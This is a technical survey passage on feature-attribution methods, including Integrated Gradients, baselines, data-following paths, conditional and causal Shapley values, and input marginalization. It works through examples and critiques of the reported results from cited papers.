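- **C1, on-manifold evaluation:** two models that agree on the support must get identical scores.
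- **C2, conditional separation:** an input must get zero if, once we know all the other inputs, it provides no further information about the model's forecast.

It claims that no "flat" method can satisfy both causality and faithfulness to the data. A flat method scores each input without accounting for the values of the other inputs that may carry its effect.

The proof uses two cases. Let $x_1$ be yesterday's value and $x_2$ today's, both with an average of zero. In the first case, today's value equals yesterday's plus random noise. The model $f_1 = x_2$ doesn't use yesterday's value, while $f_2 = x_2 - 2x_1$ does. One possible score measures how far knowing yesterday's value alone moves the expected forecast. If yesterday's value was 3, the expected forecast is 3 for $f_1$ and $3 - 6 = -3$ for $f_2$. The average size of the shift is the same for both models, so they get the same score.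 This score also violates C2, because it is positive for $f_1$ even though yesterday's value adds nothing to that forecast once we know today's.

In the second case, today's value always equals yesterday's. The model $f_3 = x_2 + k(x_2 - x_1)$ then gives the same forecasts as $f_1$, but its derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $-k$ rather than zero. Derivatives therefore violate C1. This is the $x_1 + k(x_1 - x_2)$ example with the two features swapped.

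Both steps are correct, but they cover only scores that condition on a single input and scores based on derivatives. The paper extends the first step to SHAP on the grounds that SHAP's scores must be positive whenever the single-input score is, but its own experiment contradicts this. The table shows the scores that three of the tested methods gave yesterday's value. KernelSHAP, the standard version of SHAP, computes interventional values, saliency uses the size of the derivative, and WinIT replaces features with plausible values.

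| Method | $f_1$ (should be 0) | $f_2$ (should be positive) | $f_3$ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP gives yesterday's value a score of zero in $f_1$, as the dummy property guarantees. According to a separate theorem in the paper, both versions of SHAP give it a nonzero score in $f_1$, but only the conditional version does. The interventional version does violate C1, but because of $f_3$.

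*MinShap* (2026) explains why conditional Shapley values violate C2. They average a feature's contribution over all sets of known features, so a feature that adds nothing once we know all the others can still get credit from smaller sets. Suppose $x_1$ affects $x_2$, which affects $x_3$, which affects the outcome, and each step adds noise. If $x_1$ and each noise term have variance 1, the features explain a variance of 3 in the outcome. The Shapley values are 1/3 for $x_1$, 5/6 for $x_2$ and 11/6 for $x_3$, although $x_1$ and $x_2$ add nothing once we know $x_3$.

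The time-series paper describes WinIT and similar methods as the most promising because they avoid the false positives in $f_1$ and $f_3$. But WinIT also gave yesterday's value a score of zero in $f_2$, where that value matters, so a method that returned zero for everything would have produced the same row.

The treatment of $f_3$ has a deeper problem. The paper requires zero influence for yesterday's value because today's value already determines the forecast. But yesterday's value also determines the forecast, so C2 requires zero influence for today's value too. Neither value then gets credit for the forecast, even though the forecast varies, as in the proof with $A$ and $B$. The paper nevertheless draws a direct link from today's value to the forecast. It also states that a nonzero average derivative establishes such a link, but $f_3$ is a counterexample.

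The paper gives two different diagnoses of the failure. Its abstract blames the way existing methods compute their scores, while a later passage blames the use of a single number per input and recommends a table indexed by source, target and time lag. The first diagnosis is the right one, because a single number can satisfy both conditions. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines conditional importance as the increase in the best achievable prediction error when one feature is missing and all the others are available. Applied to a model's own forecasts, with squared error, this is

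$$\psi_j = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-j})\big],$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all features except $j$. It depends only on outputs for real inputs, so it satisfies C1. It is zero exactly when the other features determine the forecast, so it satisfies C2. For yesterday's value it gives zero in $f_1$ and $f_3$, and in $f_2$ it gives 2 if yesterday's value and the noise both have a variance of 1.

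Conditional importance is not a flat method, so it doesn't refute the theorem. It also doesn't resolve the original conflict. If a model hires strong applicants, and all of the men and none of the women in the pool are strong, then strength and gender each have a conditional importance of zero.

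## How do gradient and path methods stay close to the data?

The simplest way to keep an influence measure on the data is to take the model's derivative at one real input. This is distributional influence with a single instance as the distribution of interest, and it never runs the model on an invented record. However, it misses any effect that has levelled off, a problem researchers call saturation. For $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, the derivative is 0 because the function is flat there, even though lowering $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

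*Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, describes a photograph of a fireboat that Google's Inception network labeled "fireboat" with probability 0.999961. In a linear model with no constant term, multiplying each pixel value by the output's derivative with respect to that pixel and adding up the results would give exactly the model's output. For the fireboat the sum was 0.000046, and the highlighted pixels included an area below a bridge that seemed irrelevant. When the photograph's brightness was scaled up from zero, the probability jumped at low brightness and was flat above about 20%, so the derivative at the original photograph describes only the flat part.

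### Integrated Gradients

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed Integrated Gradients in 2017 to deal with saturation. It has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for missing information, such as a black image.
2. Draw a straight line from the baseline to the input $x$. The point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along is $x' + \alpha(x - x')$.
3. Average the derivative with respect to feature $i$ over the line.
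4. Multiply this average by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value.

As a formula, the score is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x' + \alpha(x - x')} d\alpha.$$

For $f(x) = \min(x,1)$ at $x = 2$ with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 between the input and the baseline gives a score of 1, the full change in the output.

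With several features, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the method satisfies completeness. For example, the scoring model $20 + (\text{kilograms}) \times (\text{years of education})/10$ gives 80 points to an applicant who lifts 50 kg and has 12 years of education, and 20 points to a baseline of zero for both features. Along the line from the baseline to the applicant, the derivative with respect to kilograms rises from 0 to 1.2, with an average of 0.6, so lifting gets a score of $50 \times 0.6 = 30$. The derivative with respect to education rises from 0 to 5, with an average of 2.5, so education gets $12 \times 2.5 = 30$. The two scores add up to 60, the difference between the applicant's points and the baseline's.

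The third step is distributional influence, with points spread evenly along the line as the distribution of interest:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\,\chi_i(f, P_{\text{line}}).$$

Leino and colleagues noted this connection. The average in the third step is therefore faithful to the line, but the line may be far from the data. In the last example, the line starts at a person who can't lift anything and never went to school. In the fireboat example, the largest derivatives come from photographs at less than a fifth of their normal brightness, and few training photographs are likely to be that dark.

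Leaving the data can also help show which feature a model uses. Model A is the earlier model, whose score rises steeply from 0 to 100 points between 40 and 60 kg, where there are no applicants. Model B ignores lifting, and its score rises in the same way between 10 and 14 years of education. If one group of applicants is below both rises and the other is above both, the two models give every applicant the same score, and every derivative at a real record is zero.

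Suppose an applicant lifts 70 kg and has 16 years of education, while the baseline applicant lifts 30 kg and has 8 years. Integrated Gradients gives all 100 points to lifting in model A and all 100 to education in model B. This correctly identifies the feature each model uses, which the derivatives at real records could not show. However, the attributions differ only because the models behave differently between the two groups, where there are no applicants. The applicants' scores fix the total of 100, but how a model splits it between the features may depend on arbitrary details of training.

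### Choosing a baseline

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog recommends a neutral baseline, one for which the model's output is close to zero. The baseline should also be far enough from the input for the line between them to leave the flat region. A black image usually meets both conditions in object recognition, but it creates a blind spot for pixels that are already black. These pixels don't differ from the baseline, so step 4 multiplies their average derivatives by zero.

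*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of black jets. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients marked the jets as unimportant, apart from some artefacts around their edges, even though they were the objects being classified. A white baseline would cause the same problem for white objects.

Pieter-Jan Kindermans and others raise another objection by shifting all the inputs. Leino and colleagues cite them for the point that a badly chosen baseline can give undesirable attributions. Suppose the moving company's original model gives 2 points per kilogram lifted, and an applicant lifts 50 kg. With a baseline of zero, lifting gets 100 points. The company then starts recording lifting as kilograms above 20 and adjusts the model so that everyone keeps the same score. The applicant's entry is now 30, and with the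 same baseline of zero, lifting gets only 60 points.

The applicant and the decisions haven't changed, and the derivative is still 2. The attribution changed because "zero" used to mean a person who lifts nothing and now means a person who lifts 20 kg. Setting the new baseline to −20 restores the 100 points. An analyst can therefore still use a baseline, but has to choose it as a particular person or image and shift it whenever the data shift. For example, image software often subtracts an average from the pixel values, and an input of all zeros is then no longer a black image.

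One could also define the baseline by the model's output. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) starts from the photograph, alters it step by step until the classifier gives every class nearly the same probability, and adds up the derivatives along this route. Here "no information" means nearly equal class probabilities, so nobody has to decide whether black, white or grey is neutral. But nothing in the procedure ensures that the altered images are realistic. It penalises rough images and rough changes, and a smooth image can still be unlike any photograph.

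### Baselines from the data

Expected gradients, a method by Gabriel Erion and others (2021), draws the baseline at random from a reference distribution, usually the data, and averages Integrated Gradients over many draws:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P}\big[\text{IG}_i(x; x')\big].$$

The scores add up to the output for $x$ minus the average output over the baselines. For $f(x) = \min(x,1)$ at $x = 2$, with baselines of 0 and 2 equally likely, the two Integrated Gradients scores are 1 and 0, so the expected gradients score is their average, 1/2. For a linear model, the score of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which equals its interventional Shapley value.

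This solves both problems with the black image. A black pixel can get credit because most other photographs aren't black at that spot, and if the company changes how it records lifting, the baselines change too. But a score now depends on the pool. Under the linear model, an applicant who lifts 50 kg gets zero points for lifting in a pool that averages 50 kg, and 20 points in a pool that averages 40 kg.

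Both ends of each line are now real inputs, but the points between them usually aren't. Suppose real images have three pixels in a row, exactly one of them bright. The midpoint of $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ is $(\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12)$, which has two dim dots instead of one bright dot. Similarly, a blend of a cat photograph and a car photograph looks like a double exposure. On a path of realistic images between the two dot images, the dot would have to move across the middle pixel.

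Genetic data have the same problem in a discrete form. A person carries zero, one or two copies of a genetic variant, so a point halfway between zero and one copy describes nobody. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) points out that rounding each value to a valid number of copies isn't enough, because nobody in the data may have the resulting combination of values. It therefore builds its path from the genotypes of people in the study.

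### Paths that follow the data

Integrated Gradients extends easily to a curved path. Divide the path into short steps, multiply the derivative by the feature's change in each step, and add up the results. If $\gamma(t)$ is the position on the path at time $t$, the score is

$$\Phi_i(f, \gamma) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\gamma(t)} \frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\, dt.$$

*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a given path, this is the only scoring rule that satisfies certain axioms, but the path must still be chosen. The axioms include completeness, linearity and a version of the dummy property, and they require each feature's score to depend only on that feature's own contributions along the path.

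Enhanced Integrated Gradients, by Anupama Jha and others (2020), stays close to the data by linking each data point to its nearest neighbours and taking the shortest chain of links from the baseline to the input. The model still has to run on blends of records, but the records in each blend are similar.

Salek and Enguehard compared Enhanced Integrated Gradients with other methods on 10,000 points in the shape of two interlocking half-moons. They ranked the points by the sum of the absolute values of their two scores and checked whether the top half belonged to the class that the scores explain. Random scores would get 0.30 on this test and perfect ones 0.60. Enhanced Integrated Gradients got 0.470, and the ordinary straight-line path got 0.487. Following the data therefore brought no improvement, but the test is weak evidence about realism because it mainly penalises positive and negative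 scores that cancel.

Nearest neighbours are too far apart in a space of images, so Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) used a generative model in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*. They assumed that realistic images form a curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible images. To learn this surface, they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter code and reconstructs the image from it. The code had 9,216 numbers for an image of 110,592 pixel values.

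To build a path, the method encodes the baseline and the photograph and places a row of codes on the straight line between them. It then adjusts the codes in between to make the differences between successive decoded images as small as possible. The result approximates a geodesic, the shortest route along the surface. Finally, the method decodes the codes and adds up the classifier's derivatives along the resulting images.

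They tested the method on photographs of pets and flowers. For pets, the largest change in the explanation after a small change to the photograph was 0.17, compared with 0.87 for Integrated Gradients. Infidelity, the squared error in predicting from the scores how the output responds to larger changes, was 1.86, compared with 7.65. The flower results were similar. They also altered photographs so that Integrated Gradients would produce a misleading explanation while the classifier's output stayed the same. On a scale where 1 means the explanation did not change, their method scored between 0.71 and 0.91, and Integrated Gradients between 0.35 and 0.48.

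These differences are large, but it is unclear how much of them comes from the curved path. The attack targeted Integrated Gradients, and Zaher and colleagues acknowledged that new attacks could target their own method. The autoencoder also removes some of the attacker's changes when it reconstructs an image. Testing a straight-line path between the codes would have separated the autoencoder's effect from the curve's. Zaher and colleagues showed pictures for that variant, and in one case the result looked much like the curved path's, but they left it out of their results tables.

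The method also needs two adjustments that weaken its connection to real data. The autoencoder couldn't reconstruct plain black or white images, so Zaher and colleagues added these to its training data. This lets the path start at a black image, but doesn't make that image any more like a photograph of a dog. They also trained the classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions, so a user with an existing classifier would have to retrain it.

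Zhang and colleagues trained a flow model, which gradually turns random noise into images. They ran it backwards from the photograph to find a matching noise image, which served as the baseline, and then forwards to get the path. Because the path starts at noise, only its last part can be close to real photographs, and they did not claim that it stays on the data.

One drawback is that the explanation now depends on a second model. Training the flow model three times with different random seeds produced pixel rankings with an average correlation of only 0.66. A further round of training, which straightens the paths, raised this to 0.88.

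Zhang and colleagues also deleted the highest-ranked pixels and measured the remaining class score, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the score was 0.456 for the flow and 0.670 for Integrated Gradients, with a reported spread of about 0.97 for each. On photographs of celebrities, the two were almost equal, at 0.184 and 0.188. They also ran Integrated Gradients on a straight line between the flow's own endpoints. The straight line did slightly better than the flow when they deleted pixels and slightly worse when they inserted them.

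This comparison is the most informative because it varies only the path. It suggests that any advantage came from the choice of baseline. But the flow's paths were only 1 to 2 per cent longer than straight lines, so we can't infer much from the result about paths that bend more.

Geodesic Integrated Gradients (Salek and Enguehard) has a similar name to the manifold method, but it measures a path's length by the total amount the model's output changes along it. The shortest path therefore avoids regions where the output is steep. The method needs no model of the data, and nothing keeps the path near the data.

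On 100 photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, hiding the pixels that the method ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 0.27 across different numbers of hidden pixels, compared with 0.21 for Integrated Gradients. Computing an explanation took about 14 minutes per photograph, compared with about a second for Integrated Gradients. The results were reported without confidence intervals, and the test itself runs the classifier on photographs with missing parts.

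Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, also don't use a model of the data. Their path adds the broad structure of the image first and the fine detail last. They say that this justifies how they build the path but doesn't guarantee that the resulting scores are faithful.

| Method | Path | Model of the data | Where it leaves the data |
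|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Straight line from a chosen baseline | None | Often at the baseline and along most of the line |
| Expected gradients | Straight lines from real inputs | None, only a sample | Between the endpoints |
| Enhanced Integrated Gradients | Chain of neighbouring records | None, only a dense sample | Briefly, between neighbours |
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | Shortest route through decoded images | Autoencoder | At a black baseline, and wherever the autoencoder is inaccurate |
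| Flow path | From matched noise to the image | Flow model | At the noisy end |
| Geodesic Integrated Gradients | Route around steep regions | None | Anywhere |

### Which guarantees survive on a curved path

On any path, completeness guarantees only that the scores sum to the change in output between the path's endpoints. In the manifold method, these endpoints are reconstructions, so the scores explain the classifier's output for a reconstructed photograph, which may differ from its output for the original. Approximating the integral with a finite number of steps also introduces error. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on bird photographs, the sum of the scores differed from the change in output by 19% with 10 steps, 5% with 50 and 1.3% with 200.

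Path methods still give zero attribution to a feature that the model ignores, because the model's derivative with respect to that feature is zero everywhere. Conditional Shapley values do not guarantee this.

A path that bends to follow the data can violate symmetry, which requires equal scores for two features that the model treats alike if they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline. Salek and Enguehard explain that the straight line is the only path that guarantees symmetry for every model. Suppose a model multiplies strength by education, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and we explain the record $(1,1)$ from a baseline of $(0,0)$. On the straight line, each feature gets a score of 1/2. But if the applicants' records form an L-shape, a path through the data might first raise education to 1 and then raise strength. Strength is 0 while education rises, so the output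 doesn't change and education gets a score of 0. Strength gets a score of 1. The model treats the two features identically, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from the shape of the data.

Salek and Enguehard also claimed that positive and negative scores never cancel in their method. Under their theorem, the absolute values of the scores add up to the absolute change in the output exactly when the path is a geodesic. This can't hold in general. For $f = x_1 - x_2$, every path from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$ gives the scores 2 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 3, while the output changes by only 1. The proof assumes that a geodesic always runs in the direction of steepest change, but here a path in that direction never reaches $(2,1)$. The property isn't obviously desirable either, since the second feature does lower the output.

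Even when a path contains only real inputs, the scores can depend on how the model behaves away from the data, because the data may not determine the model's derivatives. If two features are always equal, for example, the earlier model $x_1 + k(x_1 - x_2)$ gets scores of $1+k$ and $-k$ along the path of real records from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, and $k$ can take any value without changing the model's output on the data.

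*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) measures how much of an image classifier's explanation lies in directions in which real images vary. On six datasets, the plain derivative did better than chance but worse than all three alternatives tested, including Integrated Gradients, even though it is the only one of these methods that uses only real images.

One possible reason is the multiplication in step 4. Another alternative multiplies the derivative at the real image by the pixel values, and this alone improved the alignment on every dataset. On two of them, it aligned better than Integrated Gradients.

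## Can absent features be replaced by plausible values?

An analyst can replace absent features with plausible values by estimating how the features vary together. For example, to remove the lifting entry from a woman's record, the analyst draws a new entry from the women in the pool rather than from the whole pool. Averaging the model's output over such draws gives the conditional value function.

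Replacing absent features with plausible values is easy when gender is the only feature left in the record. When several measurements are left, hardly any other applicant matches all of them, so the analyst has to estimate how the absent features are distributed given the present ones. Any error in that estimate carries over to the scores.

### Estimators for tables

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, proposed four estimators for ordinary tables of data.

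The Gaussian estimator fits a normal distribution to all the features, using their averages $\mu$ and their covariances $\Sigma$. If $S$ is the set of present features and $\bar S$ the set of absent ones, the absent features again follow a normal distribution, with average

$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S).$$

For example, suppose applicants lift 50 kg and weigh 75 kg on average, both with a standard deviation of 10 kg, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8. For someone who weighs 85 kg, the estimator draws lifting entries with an average of 58 kg and a standard deviation of 6 kg. It goes wrong when the data don't have this shape. If everyone lifts either less than 40 kg or more than 60 kg, it will still draw many entries near 50 kg.

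The copula estimator avoids that error by converting each feature's values into ranks and the ranks into normally distributed numbers, applying the Gaussian method, and converting the results back to the original scale. Each new value is then realistic for its feature, but the combination can still be unrealistic if the ranks are related in a way that a normal distribution can't describe.

The nearest-neighbour estimator assumes no particular shape. It measures the distance $D$ between the present features of the record and the same features in each training record, and gives the training record the weight

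$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The method then replaces the record's absent features with those of each training record in turn, and takes the weighted average of the model's outputs. With one present feature and $\sigma = 0.1$, a training record 0.1 standard deviations away has a weight of 0.61, and one 0.3 away has a weight of 0.01. If $\sigma$ is too small, the average depends on a handful of records and is noisy. Increasing $\sigma$ gives dissimilar records more weight, and the average approaches the interventional value as $\sigma$ grows without limit.

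Neighbours also become scarce as the number of present features grows. Aas and colleagues therefore added a combined estimator that uses neighbours when at most three features are present and the Gaussian or copula method otherwise.

They tested the estimators on simulated data because the true conditional Shapley values are unknown for real data. The table gives the average absolute error in one test with ten skewed features and a model made of many decision trees.

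| Estimator | Average error |
|---|---|
| Independent draws (KernelSHAP) | 1.182 |
| Copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.307 |
| Neighbours and copula combined | 0.236 |
| Neighbours and Gaussian combined | 0.199 |

The independent draws in the top row estimate the interventional value, which is a different quantity, so that row doesn't really show an estimation failure. The other rows can be compared with one another, and their order depended on the data. The Gaussian method generally did best when the features were normally distributed, and in three dimensions the neighbour method did best when the features formed two separate clusters.

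Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, one group of features raised the predicted risk more than any other group according to the combined estimator, but lowered it the most according to independent draws. Aas and colleagues trusted the combined estimator more because of the simulations. The example shows that the choice of method matters in practice, but not which explanation is right, because the two methods estimate different quantities.

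### Estimators that a network learns

Frye and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate conditional values, in two ways.

The generative estimator uses a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder turns a record into a code and a decoder turns the code back into a record. A second encoder receives only the present features and learns to produce the codes that the first would produce from the whole record. To fill in the absent features, the analyst draws a code from the second encoder and decodes it. The same autoencoder works for explaining any model of the same data, but if it has learned the data badly, the model being explained will still run on unrealistic records.

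Their supervised estimator trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the original model's output from records with some features hidden, instead of filling in the hidden values. Training minimises the squared error, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the model's average output over all records that share the visible features. This average is the conditional value function. For example, if the only visible feature is that an applicant is a man, and the model gives half the men 0 points and half 100, the surrogate's best prediction is 50.

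Unlike the other estimators described so far, the surrogate learns from the model's outputs for real records, so the model never has to run on an invented one. However, each new model needs its own surrogate, and any error in the surrogate becomes an error in the explanation.

Frye and colleagues measured the squared difference between each estimate, based on part of a record, and the model's output for the whole record. This difference can't be zero, because part of a record doesn't determine the output. The drug-use data has only ten yes-or-no features, so they could find exact matches and calculate that the best achievable value was 0.0436. The surrogate reached 0.0441, the generative estimator 0.0536 and independent draws 0.0634. On images of handwritten digits, the same three methods scored 0.0121, 0.0257 and 0.0448. The surrogate was trained to minimise this measure, which gives it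 an advantage, but its closeness to the optimum on the drug data is still good evidence that it works. It also needed about a tenth as many runs as the generative estimator to reach the same precision.

### Painting over parts of an image

In images, the absent features are patches of pixels, which a generative model can fill with plausible content. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) used a network that other researchers had trained to fill in missing parts of photographs. Its method, FIDO, looks for the smallest set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to recognise the object. FIDO gives each pixel a probability of being kept, draws a set of pixels to keep, fills in the rest to match, and runs the classifier. It then adjusts the probabilities and repeats. The whole search takes about a minute per photograph.

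They compared this with cruder ways of filling the gaps: random colours, a blurred copy of the photograph, and the average colour of the training images. In one test, they drew a box around the important pixels, enlarged its contents to full size, and ran the classifier on it. The score is lower when a small box still lets the classifier recognise the object. It was −0.02 with the best generative model and 0.73 to 0.84 with the cruder fillings.

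Another test compared the boxes with ones people had drawn around the objects. The best generative model did worst, with an error rate of 57%, against 51% to 53% for the crude fillings and 47% for a fixed box in the middle of every image. Chang and colleagues had expected this, because their method marks only the few pixels the classifier relies on, while people draw boxes around whole objects. Their explanation is reasonable, since a classifier can recognise a bird from its head alone.

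However, the small size of the marked regions may be partly due to the generative model. If someone hides a duck's beak, a good generative model will paint a new beak, and the classifier will still recognise a duck. The beak then seems unnecessary, even if the classifier relies on it. A worse generative model would paint something else, so the explanation of the same classifier would change. Chang and colleagues acknowledged that the quality of the generative model limits their method, but in this example a better model makes the beak's importance harder to see.

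### Sampling words

Text classifiers raise the same problem, because deleting a word or replacing it with a blank symbol produces a sentence unlike those in the training data. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier labelled positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a blank symbol lowered the probability to 0.890, so the comma looked important.

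They instead used BERT, which had already learned to predict hidden words, so they didn't need to fit a new model. BERT gives each word (or punctuation mark) $w$ in its vocabulary a probability of appearing in the gap. The classifier runs on the sentence with each candidate, and the method averages the results:

$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{rest}) = \sum_w p(\text{positive} \mid w, \text{rest})\; p(w \mid \text{rest}).$$

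The word's score is the original log odds minus the log odds of this average. In the example, replacing the comma with "not" lowers the classifier's probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 there, so this replacement lowers the average by only about 0.001.

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so running the classifier on all of them is slow. Skipping candidates with a probability below 0.00001 left 791 on average and hardly changed the scores.

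Kim and colleagues used a corpus of film reviews in which single words are labelled for sentiment. Neutral words had an average score of 0.053 with their method and 0.175 with blank symbols, which supports the claim that blanks exaggerate the importance of such words. They also replaced the highest-scoring words and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's remaining confidence, which was 0.497 with their method and 0.528 with blanks (lower is better). This difference is small, and the test probably favours their method because both draw replacement words from BERT.

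The scores also depend on how well the language model predicts the kind of text being classified. In one example, with the same classifier, "film" had a score of 0.256 using the standard BERT and 0.007 using a BERT trained further on the reviews. The further-trained BERT presumably gave "film" a high probability in that gap.

A word also gets a score close to zero when the context makes it nearly certain, even if the classifier depends entirely on that word. If the language model predicts the original word with a probability of 0.99, almost every replacement leaves the sentence unchanged.

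### Credit for features that a model ignores

Hiding one feature at a time can therefore take credit away from features the model uses, as in the examples of the beak and the predictable word. Conditional Shapley values, which average over many sets of hidden features, also give credit to features the model doesn't use. In the pool where all the men and none of the women are strong, gender gets a credit of 1/4 even though the model uses only strength.

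Such credit is useful for finding proxies for a feature that a company left out of its model, and for studying the data. But it misleads an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses a protected attribute. A small conditional score isn't evidence that the model uses a feature, because an estimated correlation is rarely exactly zero, even between unrelated features.

Scoring correlated features as a group is a partial remedy. Aas and colleagues sorted the 28 bank-account features into 12 groups and added up the scores within each. It then matters less if credit moves between features in the same group. But the auditor can't do this, because gender and strength would be in the same group.

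### Shapley values with a causal graph

Correlations don't show which feature affects which. A causal graph shows this with arrows from causes to effects. Two kinds of Shapley value use such a graph.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) kept the conditional value function but used only the orders in which causes come before their effects. The scores still add up to the change in output, but two features that contribute equally can now get different scores. The analyst doesn't need a complete graph, since knowing that one feature comes before another is enough to exclude some orders.

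In census data, for example, they put age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary conditional score for predicting income, but the largest asymmetric score. Sex predicts several of the later features, and the asymmetric calculation credits it with what it predicts through them.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, kept all the orders and changed the value function instead:

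$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)].$$

Here "do" means intervening in the world, so changing a cause also changes its effects. Janzing and colleagues used it to mean only overwriting entries in the model's input.

One of their examples has three variables: season affects temperature, and temperature affects bike rentals. Suppose a model receives season and temperature but uses only temperature, predicting 100 more rentals for each extra degree. The average winter day is 8 degrees colder than the yearly average. Today is a mild winter day, 3 degrees below the yearly average, so the model predicts 300 fewer rentals than it would at the yearly average temperature.

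With neither feature known, the expected difference is $v(\text{none}) = 0$. Knowing only that it is winter gives $v(\text{season}) = -800$. Knowing the temperature settles the prediction, so $v(\text{temperature})$ and $v(\text{both})$ are both $-300$. There are two orders:

- If season comes first, it gets −800 and temperature gets $-300 - (-800) = +500$.
- If temperature comes first, it gets −300 and season gets 0.

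The asymmetric values use only the order with season first, so they are −800 for season and +500 for temperature. The causal values average the two orders, which gives −400 for season and +100 for temperature. The ordinary conditional values are the same as the causal ones here, because season affects temperature.

The causal and conditional calculations differ when temperature causes the other feature. Suppose we replace season with ice-cream sales, and today's sales would also lead us to expect a day 8 degrees colder than average. The conditional calculation still gives −800, but the causal one gives $v(\text{sales}) = 0$, because setting the sales to a different number wouldn't change the weather. The table also includes a feature that shares a cause with temperature, such as the number of swallows in a park. Each pair lists the other feature's score first and temperature's second.

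| Other feature | Interventional | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season (affects temperature) | (0, −300) | (−400, 100) | (−800, 500) | (−400, 100) |
| Ice-cream sales (temperature affects them) | (0, −300) | (−400, 100) | (0, −300) | (0, −300) |
| Swallows (share a cause with temperature) | (0, −300) | (−400, 100) | (−400, 100) | (0, −300) |

Heskes and colleagues criticised the interventional values for giving the same explanation for a winter day and an autumn day with the same temperature, although that temperature is mild for winter and cold for autumn. This is a good objection if the reader wants to understand bike rentals, but an engineer who wants to know what the model does would prefer the interventional values, because the model treats the two days identically.

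Causal values can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores, such as season. However, Heskes and colleagues split each score into a direct part, which is the effect of changing the feature while the distribution of the absent features stays the same, and an indirect part, which is the effect of the resulting change in those features. The direct part is always zero for a feature that the model ignores, so season's −400 is entirely indirect. An auditor could therefore look only at the direct part.

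But the direct part requires unrealistic records, because it combines "winter" with temperatures from the whole year. Causal values can need such records too. To compute $v(\text{temperature})$, the analyst sets the temperature without changing the season, which produces summer days with winter temperatures. In the applicant pool, if gender affects strength, a strong man's causal scores for strength and gender are (1/4, 1/4) when the company selects for strength and (0, 1/2) when it selects men. The scores differ between the two models only because the calculation includes strong women, who don't exist in the pool. The asymmetric values don't need such records and are (0, 1/2) for both models.

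Another weakness of asymmetric values is that they can change even when the model and the data stay the same. Heskes and colleagues illustrated this with a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature has an ordinary Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from one feature to the other, the asymmetric scores become 0 for the first feature and 1/2 for the second, because knowing the first feature alone doesn't help predict the output.

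Both methods require the user to know at least part of the graph. In the software that *shapr* describes, the user must specify a full or partial causal order and, for causal values, which groups of features have a hidden common cause. A user who wrongly puts ice-cream sales before temperature will get the scores for season.

### Actual causes

A causal graph can also support explanations that list causes instead of dividing credit. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of an "actual cause" of a particular event. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, a set of features is an actual cause of a prediction under these conditions:

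1. The features have the stated values, and the model makes the prediction.
2. Changing those features would change the prediction, possibly while some other features are held at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) computes all such causes for a neural network whose inputs affect one another. In its example, a bank's network gives an applicant a default risk of 0.66, where 0.5 or more counts as high. The applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cash flow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. Changing expenses from high to low reduces the risk to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause.

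Negative cash flow is also a cause. According to the graph and this applicant's background factors, removing it would create unsecured exposure, so the risk would stay high. If we remove it but hold unsecured exposure at its actual value, "no", the risk falls below 0.5. A method that treats the features as independent would miss the effect on unsecured exposure.

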